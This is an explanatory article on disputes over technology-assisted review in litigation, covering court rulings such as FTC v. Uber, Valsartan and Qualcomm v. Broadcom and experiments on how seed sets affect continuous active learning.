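The FTC asked Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson to raise the recall target in Uber's protocol from 75% to 85%, and to make Uber hand over a random sample of the training documents it had marked non-responsive. He ruled on 2 July 2026, and eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* quotes his reasons. He noted that parties who use TAR sometimes exchange their training sets and can then bring disputes about responsiveness to the judge. The FTC could not do this because it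 never saw Uber's labels. On the 10% rate, he wrote: "There is no real way to answer that question without data." He ordered Uber to produce 300 non-privileged documents, drawn at random from those its reviewers had labelled non-responsive in the initial seed set. If the documents showed that Uber was training the software improperly, the court could order Uber to retrain it.

Uber had wanted to draw the sample from the software's final output. The FTC preferred the initial seed set because it wanted to see whether the labelling had gone wrong from the start. Hixson agreed with the FTC, partly because the 10% rate had stayed fairly constant, which suggested to him that the reviewers had applied the same standard throughout. Timing also mattered, since Uber could deliver a seed set sample by 10 July but would not have its final output until it finished producing documents on 13 July. The FTC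 still had only three days to read the sample and object before the deadline, so any retraining would almost certainly have missed it. A sample of 300 documents can reveal a habit of narrow labelling but is unlikely to reveal a rare mistake.

Both sides cited *Winfield*. Uber took it to mean that documents used to train the software are work product. K&L Gates' *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a law firm's short note on the case, similarly describes TAR methods as privileged, "especially the seed set". Hixson answered that Parker had ordered what Uber was resisting. He added that if rejected documents were work product because they reveal how lawyers think, the accepted ones would be too, and no party would ever have to produce anything.

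He read the precedent a little generously, because Parker's 300 documents came from all of the City's non-responsive documents, not specifically from its training documents. His reply on work product also deals only with what labels reveal, while Facciola and Favro were concerned with what a lawyer's choice of documents reveals. But their argument is much weaker against disclosing a sample, because 300 random documents would show an opponent little about how a lawyer had put together the whole seed set.

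Miller's objection in *Biomet*, that a judge cannot order a party to produce irrelevant documents, is harder to answer. In the reasons that eDiscovery Today quotes, Hixson does not name a rule that lets him do so. The order in the passengers' case against Uber suggests Rule 26(g), the reasonable-inquiry rule, which the court used to justify the blind check. On that view, an opponent may see a limited number of irrelevant documents because it needs them to test whether the inquiry was reasonable.

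Hixson refused to raise the recall target because the production deadline was 11 days away, so the ruling leaves open whether 75% is enough. In *Garner*, Lasnik had called a 75% target "unacceptably low", reasoning that software is not effective if it saves money only by leaving a quarter of the responsive documents hidden. Amazon's witness had argued that 70 to 80% was standard and that aiming for 85% could cost dramatically more. Amazon eventually read far more documents than its target required, so Lasnik did not have to reject the review over the 75% target.

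### An explanation of the process

The plaintiffs in *Winfield* got their samples but no explanation of the City's review process. Parker had made the City describe its predictive coding and its training of reviewers in submissions that only she would read. She concluded from them that it had trained the software properly, then ruled that they were work product. She also refused to order the City to reveal the cutoff it had used in ranking documents, though she encouraged it to share this. Private inspection let her check the City's method without exposing its legal strategy. But she had only the City's own account, and the plaintiffs' experts, who might have noticed gaps in it, never saw it.

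Other judges expect a party to explain its method before using it. Lasnik put the burden on the producing party to make a detailed proposal about its technology, which the requesting party can then discuss with its own experts. His court's model agreement already calls for parties to confer about such methods beforehand. Leen faulted Progressive for building its method alone and keeping the details from the FDIC. In those cases the producing party was still seeking approval for its software, whereas the plaintiffs in *Winfield* made their request after the City had reviewed 100,000 documents, when it looked more like discovery on discovery.

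A party that wants figures about the other side's review does best to ask for them early. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided two days before *FTC v. Uber* in the same federal district, the court refused demands for such figures because the plaintiffs had identified no specific deficiency. WilmerHale advises parties who want this information to write a disclosure requirement into the protocol before discovery begins. The passengers suing Uber had negotiated over these disclosures, and their protocol requires Uber to report how many documents went through the software, how many it produced and how many nobody read, along with the numbers behind its recall estimate.

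In England, the parties are expected to discuss their search methods early, and the judge can approve or reject those methods. In *Pyrrho v. MWB* (2016), Master Paul Matthews gave the first English judgment approving predictive coding, for a collection of about three million documents. Both sides had agreed to use it, so he did not have to decide what a reluctant party must reveal.

In *Triumph Controls v. Primus* (2018), a dispute over the sale of aerospace businesses, the claimants read about 230,000 documents themselves and left another 220,000 to software without telling the defendants beforehand. Mr Justice Coulson criticised them for this and for training the software without a senior lawyer in overall charge. He ordered a manual review of a quarter of the 220,000 documents, but did not order the claimants to reveal the training examples.

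## What did the parties accuse each other of doing?

The judge in *Triumph Controls* criticised the claimants but did not suggest that they had hidden anything. Similarly, most accusations in disputes over TAR are that the other side chose its method too late, used it carelessly or defined responsiveness too narrowly. Lawyers rarely prove a plan to hide documents, and one of the best-documented findings of deliberate hiding comes from a case that involved no classifier.

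### Emails that surfaced at trial

Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom in October 2005, claiming that products built to H.264, a video standard, infringed two Qualcomm patents. Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had taken part in the Joint Video Team, the body that wrote the standard, in 2002 and early 2003. Participants had to disclose any patents that the standard might need and license them free or on non-discriminatory terms. If Broadcom was right, Qualcomm could not sue. Qualcomm denied taking part and promised to produce any documents on the subject that a reasonable search found.

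Broadcom's only evidence was a mailing list from December 2002 that included a Qualcomm engineer's address. In January 2007, during the trial, a Qualcomm lawyer preparing the engineer to testify searched her laptop with her for the list's name, and they found 21 emails. The trial team decided that the emails were not responsive and withheld them. Four days later, another Qualcomm lawyer told the judge there was no evidence that anyone had sent an email to the list. Under cross-examination, the engineer admitted that she had received some, and Qualcomm handed over the 21 emails during the lunch break.

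Qualcomm lost the trial but still insisted that its search had been reasonable. By the end of June 2007, it had searched the email of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 documents that Broadcom had requested but never received. In *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Broadcom Corporation* (2008), Magistrate Judge Barbara Major of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California concluded that Qualcomm had intentionally withheld them to win the case. Qualcomm had found the later documents, which did not hurt its case, but not the earlier ones that contradicted it. It found those with basic search terms as soon as Broadcom threatened to go back to court. Qualcomm had to pay about $8.5 million and did not appeal.

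Qualcomm had not searched the computers of the people most likely to have the emails, including the employees it chose to testify on the subject. If it had used TAR on the documents it did collect, the software would not have processed the missing emails. Broadcom could then have inspected every training example, all correctly labeled, without noticing a gap. Broadcom learned of the emails only because it asked the right question at trial. Before the trial, two Qualcomm representatives had wrongly denied under oath that the company was involved while the team was writing the standard.

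Major also sanctioned six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers for ignoring warning signs. The trial judge set that part aside so that they could defend themselves with communications that Qualcomm had kept privileged. After about fifteen months of further discovery, Major changed her mind about them in *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Broadcom Corporation* (S.D. Cal. 2010), blaming "an incredible breakdown in communication" and finding no bad faith on their part. By the lawyers' count, fifteen Qualcomm employees had assured them on 31 occasions that the company had not taken part, or probably had not. Major found that the lawyer who signed Qualcomm's responses had made a "reasonable, although flawed" inquiry, which was enough under Rule 26(g) even though the client had misled him and the search had missed 46,000 documents.

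### Switching to TAR partway through

Parties that fight over TAR itself often accuse the other side of adopting it without warning. One such dispute arose in *In re Valsartan, Losartan, and Irbesartan Products Liability Litigation* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, where hundreds of patients claimed that contaminated blood-pressure pills had given them cancer. In June 2019 the drug maker Teva and the other parties agreed on a protocol, which the court made into an order. The protocol required them to discuss any use of TAR "as early as possible" and before using it to reduce the number of documents for review.

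The two sides then spent months negotiating search terms. Teva refused to run test searches that would have shown whether the terms were too broad. After agreeing to the terms, it complained that they were too broad, and the plaintiffs let it narrow them in June 2020. A week later, Teva announced that it was using a form of continuous active learning and might not review documents the software ranked as unlikely to be responsive. It had been consulting TAR specialists since at least November 2019.

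The plaintiffs had accepted narrower search terms on the assumption that people would read every document the terms caught, and they said they would have bargained differently had they known otherwise. A responsive email that contains none of the terms never reaches the software, so a recall figure for the software alone leaves it out, just as the 81% figure in *Global Aerospace* left out the documents the lawyers missed.

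The plaintiffs in *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), who accused the city's fire department of discriminating against women applicants, also objected to using TAR on a pool that search terms had already narrowed. Guha and colleagues cite them as arguing that TAR would make the production inaccurate. The objection to using TAR after search terms is mathematically sound but has weak legal support. Joel Schneider, the magistrate judge in *Valsartan*, accepted that ample case law allows the practice where appropriate. He objected to Teva's timing and to its designing the process alone.

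In August 2020 the two sides in *Valsartan* came close to agreeing on how Teva would use the software, but Teva refused to let the court put the agreement into an order or to let the plaintiffs read 5,000 of the documents it had marked non-responsive. It then told the court that it would have people read everything.

Teva then tested the software without telling the plaintiffs. Its reviewers read a random sample of 15,000 documents the software had rejected and found 109 responsive ones, an elusion rate of 0.73%. Teva said nearly all of the 109 duplicated documents it had already produced or were only marginally relevant. In October, it asked Schneider for permission to stop reviewing, with 260,375 documents from its highest-priority employees still unread.

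At that rate, the unread documents would include about 1,900 responsive ones. The elusion rate alone doesn't show whether recall was high or low, because recall also depends on how many responsive documents Teva had already found. The plaintiffs had only Teva's word for the 0.73%, because Teva had chosen the reviewers, run the quality control and decided what counted as responsive.

Schneider did not rule on the test. He was willing to assume the software generally worked, and said a proper evaluation would require wasteful "discovery about discovery". He found that Teva had broken the protocol by not disclosing its plans, though he saw no evidence that it had delayed for strategic reasons. He ordered it to use the process it had negotiated in August, including both terms it had rejected. The plaintiffs could pick 5,000 supposedly non-responsive documents to read, after a privilege filter.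 This sample was much larger than the 300 documents ordered in *Winfield* and *FTC v. Uber*, and the plaintiffs could look where they expected to find mistakes.

He refused the plaintiffs' requests for sanctions and for all the unread documents. He also suggested that plaintiffs in future cases should make any agreement on search terms depend on whether the other side will use TAR to leave documents unread.

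### Three million irrelevant documents

The plaintiffs in an antitrust class action against several U.S. airlines complained that United Airlines had sent them too many irrelevant documents, whereas Teva's opponents feared that its software would leave out too much. In April 2018 United used TAR to produce more than 3.5 million documents. According to the order, as posted on Docket Alarm, the plaintiffs said that only about 600,000 of these, or 17%, were responsive, and that they had to search through 2.9 million others to find them.

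The plaintiffs in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018) asked for six more months of discovery. United and Delta objected, but Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted the extension. She found that United's production "varied greatly from the control set" in recall and precision, as quoted in eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant's TAR Review Glitch*. Based on the control set, the plaintiffs had reason to expect a much cleaner production. They asked only for more time, and the judge did not need to decide whether United was to blame for the gap.

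The plaintiffs could prove their point because they had the irrelevant documents. If the control set had overstated only United's recall, they would have received too few responsive documents and had no way to count the missing ones. A requesting party is therefore much more likely to catch an error in precision than one in recall, although an error in recall can harm its case more.

A party can also bury its opponent in irrelevant documents as a tactic, and it doesn't need a classifier to do so. Guha and colleagues describe a 2021 complaint by families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting, who were suing the gun maker Remington. The families said that after seven years of litigation, Remington had sent them more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 images of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socialising.

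### A search that cost more than it found

Producing parties also make accusations, mostly about cost. Larry Lawson, a former chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems, which makes large aircraft parts, sued the company for retirement pay that it had stopped. He had advised the investment firm Elliott in a campaign to replace directors of Arconic, which makes smaller aircraft parts, and Spirit said this broke his promise not to work for competitors. The case depended on whether Spirit and Arconic were in the same business, and about $50 million was at stake.

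According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020), Lawson first asked Spirit to search the files of 69 people and their assistants for about 90 terms, including "fuselage" and "paint". One term, meant to find documents about Elliott, would have matched the names of more than 60 current or former employees. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell had him narrow the list to ten people and warned that she would at some point start making him pay. Spirit then gave him a list of the people most likely to have useful documents. He picked only three of them and sent 803 search terms.

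Mitchell limited Lawson to 25 search terms for each person. The new searches returned about 322,000 documents, and samples suggested only 5% were responsive. Spirit wanted to keep finding documents by interviewing employees, which had already produced about 39,000 pages. Lawson wanted it to use TAR on the 322,000. Spirit went ahead with TAR on the understanding that it could later ask Mitchell to shift the cost to Lawson.

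The review reached 85% recall, but only 3.3% of the 322,000 documents were responsive. Lawson then demanded about 800 more documents that the first reviewers had marked responsive. He called them critical but would not pay the estimated $40,000 to check and produce them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas rejected the demand in April 2020, noting that Spirit had already spent about $600,000 to produce fewer than 10,000 responsive documents. Mitchell wrote that Lawson's unreasonableness throughout the case "borders on the abusive".

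In June 2020 she ordered Lawson to pay for the TAR. He appealed, arguing that it had found some useful evidence, but Judge Eric Melgren of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas replied that finding useful evidence does not make a search proportionate. The bill came to $754,029.46, or about $83 for each responsive document, and Lawson also owed $94,407.25 for legal work on Spirit's fee claims. Melgren upheld the bill in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2021).

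The software found most of the relevant documents in a pool that Lawson's choices had filled with irrelevant material. The ruling did not change the ordinary rule that the producing party pays, since Mitchell relied on her repeated warnings and on what Spirit had already spent.

Elliott was funding the lawsuit, so Lawson's refusal to pay $40,000 was fair evidence of what he thought the documents were worth. The same refusal from a plaintiff without outside funding would be much weaker evidence. Such a plaintiff might also drop a reasonable request for a fuller search rather than risk a bill like Lawson's.

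### Transparency as a weapon

Lawson wanted more documents, and he had little trouble seeing how Spirit labelled them. Spirit even gave him 77 non-responsive documents to show him why his search terms were failing. Defence lawyers have made a separate complaint, that plaintiffs demand transparency to raise costs and obtain confidential material. Christine Payne and Michelle Six made it in a 2020 Law360 article. According to Guha and colleagues, Payne and Six argue that plaintiffs' lawyers have turned TAR into a weapon and are holding back innovation.

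None of the rulings discussed so far found that a plaintiff had asked for transparency in order to do harm. Judges have denied many requests for transparency, as in *Biomet* and *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, but for reasons unrelated to the plaintiffs' motives.

The complaint about cost is stronger. Schneider said the fight over transparency in *Valsartan* took an enormous amount of time and energy, though he blamed it on the party that had kept its plans to itself. The cost depends on what the requesting party wants. Handing over 300 rejected documents costs a large company very little, but letting an opponent's experts help with every round of training can take months.

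### Intent, carelessness and disagreement

| Case | Who accused whom | Accusation | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qualcomm v. Broadcom* (no TAR) | Broadcom accused Qualcomm | Hiding emails that contradicted its case | 21 emails at trial, then more than 46,000 documents | Judge found intent; Qualcomm paid about $8.5 million; its outside lawyers escaped sanctions |
| *In re Valsartan* | Patients accused Teva | Adopting TAR late and without agreement | The court-ordered protocol and Teva's own letters | Judge found a breach but no bad faith; Teva had to use the negotiated process |
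| *In re Domestic Airline Travel* | Plaintiffs accused United | Producing far more irrelevant documents than expected | About 17% of 3.5 million documents were responsive | Six more months of discovery |
| *Winfield* | Residents accused New York City | Labelling too narrowly and so training the software badly | A few documents that the City had wrongly marked | No fault found in the training; City had to hand over samples |
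| *FTC v. Uber* | The FTC accused Uber | Rejecting responsive documents | Only about 10% of documents judged responsive | Uber had to hand over 300 rejected documents |
| *Lawson v. Spirit* | Spirit accused Lawson | Demanding a costly search with little return | 3.3% of 322,000 documents were responsive | Lawson had to pay $754,029 |
| No single case | Defence lawyers accused plaintiffs' lawyers | Using transparency as a weapon | Payne and Six's article | No ruling |

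Among these cases, only *Qualcomm* ended with a finding that a party had hidden documents on purpose. Guha and colleagues note that courts usually find intent in acts such as deleting thousands of emails or installing a program to find and delete particular files. Under Rule 26(g), a judge can also sanction a party for an honest mistake, such as failing to search a database it should have known about. Judges often cannot punish gamesmanship that stays within the text of the rules, even when it is deliberate. The article gives the example of a party that produced thousands of pages minutes before a deposition.

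United's production looks more like poor work than a deliberate plan, though the judge did not decide which it was. Teva broke an agreement, which is a different fault from mislabelling or hiding documents. *Winfield* involved some human error, but much of the argument, as in *FTC v. Uber*, was about what the requests covered. Even competent reviewers disagree about responsiveness, so a sample of rejected documents will often contain some that the other side would call responsive. To show more than ordinary disagreement, a requesting party needs to find a pattern in the mistakes, such as reviewers repeatedly rejecting emails on one subject.

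Deliberate hiding can also look like a disagreement about responsiveness. Qualcomm's trial lawyers said the 21 emails were not responsive. In 2008 Major treated the decision to hold them back as a sign that the company meant to hide documents. In 2010 she accepted that the lawyers had made the decision wrongly but in good faith. Before she reached that view, Qualcomm's new lawyers had reviewed more than 1.6 million documents and the accused lawyers had taken 13 depositions, which is more work than most parties would do to find out why a reviewer rejected one email.

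### How often it happens

Nobody has reliable figures on how often parties manipulate TAR. Guha and colleagues note that sanctions for breaking discovery rules are rare, and suggest this may be because no one can reliably measure whether a party has complied. The small number of proven cases could therefore mean either that abuse is rare or that requesting parties seldom detect it.

No later estimate seems to exist. *TAR Case Law*, a list kept by the review software company Everlaw, has only two cases in which a receiving party identified problems with a TAR production, *Winfield* and *Domestic Airline Travel*. The list covers only selected rulings, so it leaves out disputes settled privately and failures that nobody noticed.

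Legal scholars David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach, quoted by Guha and colleagues, worry that automated discovery "might breed more abuse" and be harder to oversee than human review. Guha and colleagues see grounds for that worry because one model can spread a mistake across millions of documents, its accuracy figures can make judges and lawyers overconfident, and a lawyer can tamper with it in ways that are harder to spot than deleted emails.

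They still conclude that abuse is possible but preventable, and more limited than many people expect. The most damaging methods require deliberate misconduct, which the threat of sanctions should discourage, and opponents can question witnesses under oath to uncover it. *Qualcomm* gives some reason to doubt that such questioning will work. Broadcom questioned Qualcomm's chosen witnesses before trial and got the wrong answer twice, because nobody had searched those witnesses' computers or prepared them properly.

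## How much do the training examples determine what the classifier finds?

Requesting parties ask to see training examples because they expect poor examples to make the software miss documents. In experiments, this happens mostly when relevant documents are rare or training stops early. More often, the software recovers from a poor start if reviewers keep reading documents and labeling them honestly. The experimenters assumed the labels were honest, but the requesting parties in *Winfield* and *FTC v. Uber* doubted the labels.

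### How a poor seed set misleads the software

Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers are searching 100,000 emails for documents about a price increase, and all the responsive examples in their seed set are formal memos from the finance department. The software learns that words such as "margin" and "list price" mark a responsive email. The sales staff discussed the same increase in short messages that use none of those words, so the software scores them low. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking and never open a sales message, so they never label one responsive, and the software never gets the example that would correct its mistake.

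Guha and colleagues call this "tunnel vision". Irrelevant examples can cause it too. If the only mailing-list emails in a seed set are irrelevant, the software may learn to treat mailing-list emails as irrelevant. In a case like *Qualcomm*, it would then rank the decisive emails near the bottom.

Simple active learning does not always solve the problem. The lawyers review the documents whose classification is least certain, but the classifier may misclassify the sales messages with high confidence. Continuous active learning gives the lawyers a better chance of reaching those messages. Once they have read all the memos, the highest-ranked remaining documents look less and less like the seed set, and a salesperson's reply to a finance memo may lead the software to the other messages. This helps only if the lawyers are still reviewing documents when the reply comes up.

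### Experiments with different starting documents

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared continuous active learning with the two forms of one-time training, simple active and simple passive learning. The study simulated eight reviews, four on about 724,000 Enron documents and four on collections from real legal matters. Between 0.25% and 3.9% of the documents were relevant, depending on the review. The training labels were reviewers' decisions from earlier reviews, mistakes included. A separate set of judgments was used to measure the results.

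The continuous and simple active reviews started with 1,000 documents drawn from keyword search results, and the passive reviews with 1,000 random documents. Each review then added 1,000 documents at a time. These were the top-ranked documents in continuous learning, the ones with the most uncertain classifications in simple active learning, and random ones in passive learning. Cormack and Grossman counted how many documents people had to read, including the training documents, to find 75% of the relevant ones. They also reran the two active methods with random seed sets.

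The table gives the results for the Enron tasks, in thousands of documents read.

| Task | Share relevant | Continuous, keyword seed set | Continuous, random seed set | Simple active, ideal stopping point | Simple active, training stopped at 2,000 | Simple passive, ideal stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.34% | 6 | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 12 | 34 | 26 |
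| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 637 | 6 | 43 | 99 |
| Fantasy football | 1.22% | 11 | 12 | 13 | 55 | 35 |

In seven of the eight tasks, switching from a keyword seed set to a random one added at most 4,000 documents to the review under the continuous method. The exception was the forecasts task, where the number of documents read rose from 6,000 to 637,000. The random seed set for that task contained only two relevant documents, about what chance would predict at that richness, and the software could not learn effectively from them. Reading the collection in random order would have reached 75% recall after about 543,000 documents, fewer than the software required.

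Even a poor keyword search could give the software a good start. In one of the real matters, the search found only 26% of the relevant documents, and 97% of its hits were irrelevant. Continuous learning still reached 75% recall after 4,000 documents, so at least 65% of the relevant documents found by continuous learning were ones the search had missed. This suggests that a narrow start need not produce a narrow result, but the answer key in the real matters came from an earlier review, so the simulation could not reveal relevant documents which that review had missed. The Enron tasks are better evidence because assessors had judged a sample of the collection. In the task on prepaid deals, a search that found 44% of the relevant documents led to 75% recall after 6,000 documents.

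In simple active learning, the stopping point mattered more than the seed set. In the search for documents about prepaid deals, a party that stopped training after 2,000 documents would have had to read 237,000 in all to reach 75% recall. Training on 5,000 would have cut the total to 7,000. The table's ideal stopping points were identified in hindsight, which lawyers in a real case don't have. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* could inspect nearly every training document, but judging by these figures, their objection to MSL's stopping rule was at least as important as that access.

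A commentary republished by ComplexDiscovery complained that the 2014 paper partly mixed up how to choose the seed set with how to choose the later examples. The reruns with random seed sets largely separate the two questions, because they changed only the seed set.

Some lawyers argue that only a random seed set is unbiased. Cormack and Grossman respond that a random set can also bias the software. In their example, a collection holds a million emails, of which 10,000 are relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, of which 1,000 are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, and there is better than a one-in-three chance that none of them is relevant. The software might then learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman can easily imagine such a bias in simple passive learning, but find it hard to see how it could survive continuous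 learning. This is an argument rather than a test result, though, and the forecasts task shows that continuous learning can fail from a random start.

### Starting from a single document

In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) replaced the seed set of 1,000 documents with one relevant document. The software cannot learn from relevant examples alone, so in each round it adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant, which nearly all of them are when relevant documents are rare. The reviewer labels the top-ranked document, the software retrains, and the number of documents reviewed then grows by about 10% each round.

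They tried three kinds of starting document: a random relevant document, the top relevant result of a keyword search, and an artificial document made from the words of the request. For the football task, the artificial document was little more than a list of phrases such as "gambling on football". On each Enron task, the amount of reading required with the best and worst starting documents differed by at most 500 documents, out of totals between 2,200 and 8,300. All of the starting documents beat the version with 1,000 seed documents.

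Across 211 topics, many of them from news archives, they found little or no difference between the three kinds of starting document. Chance mattered much more, since two runs using the same kind of document could differ more than two kinds did on average. A lawyer therefore gains little by choosing the first document carefully, but may still get a poor result from it by chance.

On a few topics, the software found almost nothing beyond its starting document. Cormack and Grossman think this failure is easy to deal with, because the user would notice at once and start again. But in a lawsuit, the user is the producing party, which may be happy to find little. The requesting party would see only a small production and could not tell whether the software had failed or there was little to find.

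They had lawsuits in mind. They note that a reviewer in an adversarial setting may have "limited incentive to conduct the best possible search", and they wanted to leave such a reviewer fewer choices. A starting document made from the request would also avoid much of the argument in *Biomet*, because the requesting party wrote the request and the producing party could hardly call that document confidential or irrelevant. The documents the producing party's lawyers labelled afterwards would still be in dispute.

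### When the seed set matters more

In *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies*, Mahoney, Zhang and colleagues (2019), from a law firm and a consultancy, compared ways of choosing the seed set. They used four collections of 277,000 to 413,000 documents from real matters, and lawyers had already labelled every document. The researchers chose seed sets of 500 documents in five ways: at random, by two keyword methods, and by two methods that drew from groups of similar documents. They combined these with six ways of choosing the next 250 documents in each round, trained 114,933 models in all, and measured how much of the collection lawyers would have to review to reach 75% recall.

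The choice of seed set usually made little difference after many rounds of training. It mattered more in the collection with the lowest share of relevant documents (3.6%), where seed sets chosen by keyword or from groups of similar documents beat random ones in the early rounds. It also mattered more when reviewers always labelled the top-ranked documents, as in continuous active learning. Mahoney and colleagues conclude that lawyers using continuous active learning should choose the seed set carefully, although Judge Peck had written in *Rio Tinto* that its contents matter much less with that method.

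They may both be right, because they have different kinds of review in mind. Mahoney and colleagues wanted a classifier that could sort the documents nobody had read. A classifier trained only on top-ranked documents is slow to learn how to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. In one collection, simple active learning took 25 rounds to reach its best performance, while training on top-ranked documents took 148. In continuous active learning, the software decides only the reading order, so a poor classifier wastes reviewers' time, but they miss relevant documents only if they stop too soon.

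The sensitive case that Mahoney and colleagues found is also common in lawsuits. Seven of the eight tasks in the 2014 experiments had a richness below 3.6%, and Cormack and Grossman say such figures are typical of the matters they have worked on. The richness in *Garner* was lower than in any of these tests. Three of the four collections that Mahoney and colleagues used involved a search for privileged documents rather than responsive ones, so their results may not apply exactly to searches for responsive documents.

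Reviewers had more control over the starting point in a 2016 research exercise by Pickens, Gricks and colleagues, from the vendor Catalyst. The reviewers began each topic with either one search query or several, and left the rest to continuous learning. Mahoney and colleagues cite this work as finding that the starting conditions affected the outcome.

### Small topics and single documents

Most of these experiments count how many relevant documents the software finds. A requesting party also cares which ones it misses, and a review can find most of the relevant documents while missing every document on one subject.

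In *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) simulated reviews for requests with several parts and found that continuous active learning achieved high recall on each part as well as overall.

Guha and colleagues want tests on more collections, requests of more varied sizes and other algorithms before they consider this settled. They point to other fields in which software did well on average but badly on an important group. Some programs that read chest X-rays, for example, did poorly on patients without a chest drain, apparently because they had learned to detect the drain instead of the disease. They imagine a classifier used for two discovery requests, one with 100,000 responsive documents about patent filings and the other with 21 about a standards body. The classifier could miss all 21 and still find more than 99.9%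 of the responsive documents.

They also ran a small simulation modelled on *Qualcomm*. They hid two relevant documents, an email chain sent to the standards body's mailing list and the notes of one of its meetings, among 1,329 irrelevant emails. The irrelevant emails came from a Linux mailing list and from questions about the H.264 standard on an online forum. They gave a simple active learning program the email chain as its seed and labelled one document per round. The program confidently classified the meeting notes as irrelevant until about round 400. Lawyers who stopped before then would have missed the only other relevant document.

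The simulation shows that the mechanism is real but not how common it is. Guha and colleagues call it an illustration that uses a very simple model and may not hold for other software. The program also did better than chance, since someone reading in random order would have needed about 665 documents on average to find the notes. But it was confident in the wrong answer, and a lawyer who trusted its score at round 300 would have had no reason to look further. Cormack and Grossman's rule for continuous learning is to stop when irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones by more than 1,000. That rule would have taken a reviewer past round 400, but in so small a collection it means reading about three-quarters of the documents.

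### Six weaknesses

Guha and colleagues list six weaknesses in technology-assisted review. Most can arise from carelessness as easily as from intent, and the result looks much the same.

| Weakness | Effect on the result | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative seed set | The software ranks a whole group of relevant documents low | Seed documents drawn at random from every group of similar documents; tests of the finished review |
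| Misleading or garbled documents | The software misjudges certain documents or learns a false rule from them | Removing duplicates; correcting misspellings; letting the opponent test the classifier on its own examples |
| One classifier for several requests | A large request drowns out a small one | Separate results for each request, or separate classifiers |
| Stopping too early | Nobody reaches the documents the software would have found later | A recall target, checked on a random sample of unread documents |
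| Overall figures only | A good total hides poor results on one kind of document | Figures for each kind of document |
| Unequal experience | A frequent litigant knows which documents its software tends to miss, and its opponent does not | Public test collections; questions about why the party chose its settings |

Duplicates and bad text cause unintended errors. In *Oracle v. Google*, an automatic system had saved drafts of an email that Google regarded as work product. The drafts lacked the usual signs of a protected document, so Google's screening software missed them and Google produced eight by mistake. That error hurt the producing party, but a similar one could hide a responsive document. If old scanning software garbles a name, for example, the classifier cannot connect the document with others that use the name.

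These checks also have limits. Public test collections for this kind of software are small and dated, so a requesting party may find none that resembles the documents in its case. Splitting the results by request or document type works poorly when a category contains only a handful of documents. If a category has 21 documents among hundreds of thousands, an ordinary random sample would probably include none of them.

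Guha and colleagues doubt that many deliberate attempts to exploit these weaknesses would fully succeed. The requests in a case are often related, so documents found for one help the software find documents for another. Continuous learning can also correct a bad start. But in a later book chapter, *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano admit that their remedies are "not bulletproof". They add that using the software properly takes a deep understanding of both machine learning and discovery, which many requesting parties would have to pay for.

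### Would the seed set reveal the problem?

Of the six weaknesses, only the unrepresentative seed set is a fault in the choice of seed documents. Even there, the danger lies in the documents the set leaves out, which the requesting party does not see. The distributor suing the manufacturer would see a set of finance memos, all correctly labelled, and would have no reason to ask about sales messages unless it already suspected they existed. An opponent that knows the business well, such as a competitor or regulator, might notice the gap.

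The seed set reveals even less about the other weaknesses. It doesn't show when the lawyers stopped or how they calculated their results. Review software also commonly ignores rare words, so a project's code name might never reach the classifier. Someone reading the training documents would see the name and assume the software had used it. Guha and colleagues therefore recommend that parties disclose how the software prepares the text.

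Grossman and Cormack went further in a 2014 reply to two lawyers who had written about Rule 26(g), the reasonable-inquiry rule. They warned, in a passage quoted by Guha and colleagues, that disclosing the seed or training set "offers false comfort to the requesting party". Their experiments support them on the choice of seed documents. In continuous learning, quite different starting points usually led to similar results, so an opponent who approves the seed set or finds a flaw in it has learned little about the outcome.

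Cormack and Grossman's 2014 experiments assumed that the reviewers labelled documents in good faith, but the reviewers did make mistakes. In one matter, only 31% of the documents they marked relevant really were, and continuous learning still reached 75% recall after 11,000 documents. The researchers concluded that one fallible reviewer can label the training documents, without a senior partner or a committee from both sides. But these reviewers mostly erred by marking too many documents relevant, and none missed more than about 16% of the relevant ones. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about reviewers who read a request too narrowly.

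Narrow labelling does more harm than a narrow seed set because reviewing more documents reinforces it instead of correcting it. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers decide that sales messages about prices fall outside the request. When one reaches the top of the ranking, they reject it, and the software ranks the others lower. The same lawyers would probably reject sales messages in the final quality check too, so their own figures would look good despite the missing messages.

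An opponent can catch this only by seeing some of the labels. In *Winfield*, the plaintiffs' evidence of narrow labelling was a few rejected documents that came to light by accident. In *FTC v. Uber*, the judge ordered 300 rejected documents from the seed set to allow the same kind of check. If Uber's reviewers had wrongly rejected one document in twenty, a random sample of that size should contain about 15 of them, enough to show a pattern. But if they had wrongly rejected one in a thousand, the sample would have only about a one-in-four chance of containing any.

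In continuous learning, a sample from all the rejected documents is a better source of labels than the seed set, because it would cover topics that came up after the start. Guha and colleagues instead suggest that when a producing party checks its finished review and finds relevant documents that the software had rejected, the other side should be able to read them. If those documents differ markedly from the ones the other side has received, or contain something valuable that appears nowhere else, it has grounds to challenge the search. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division already does something similar.

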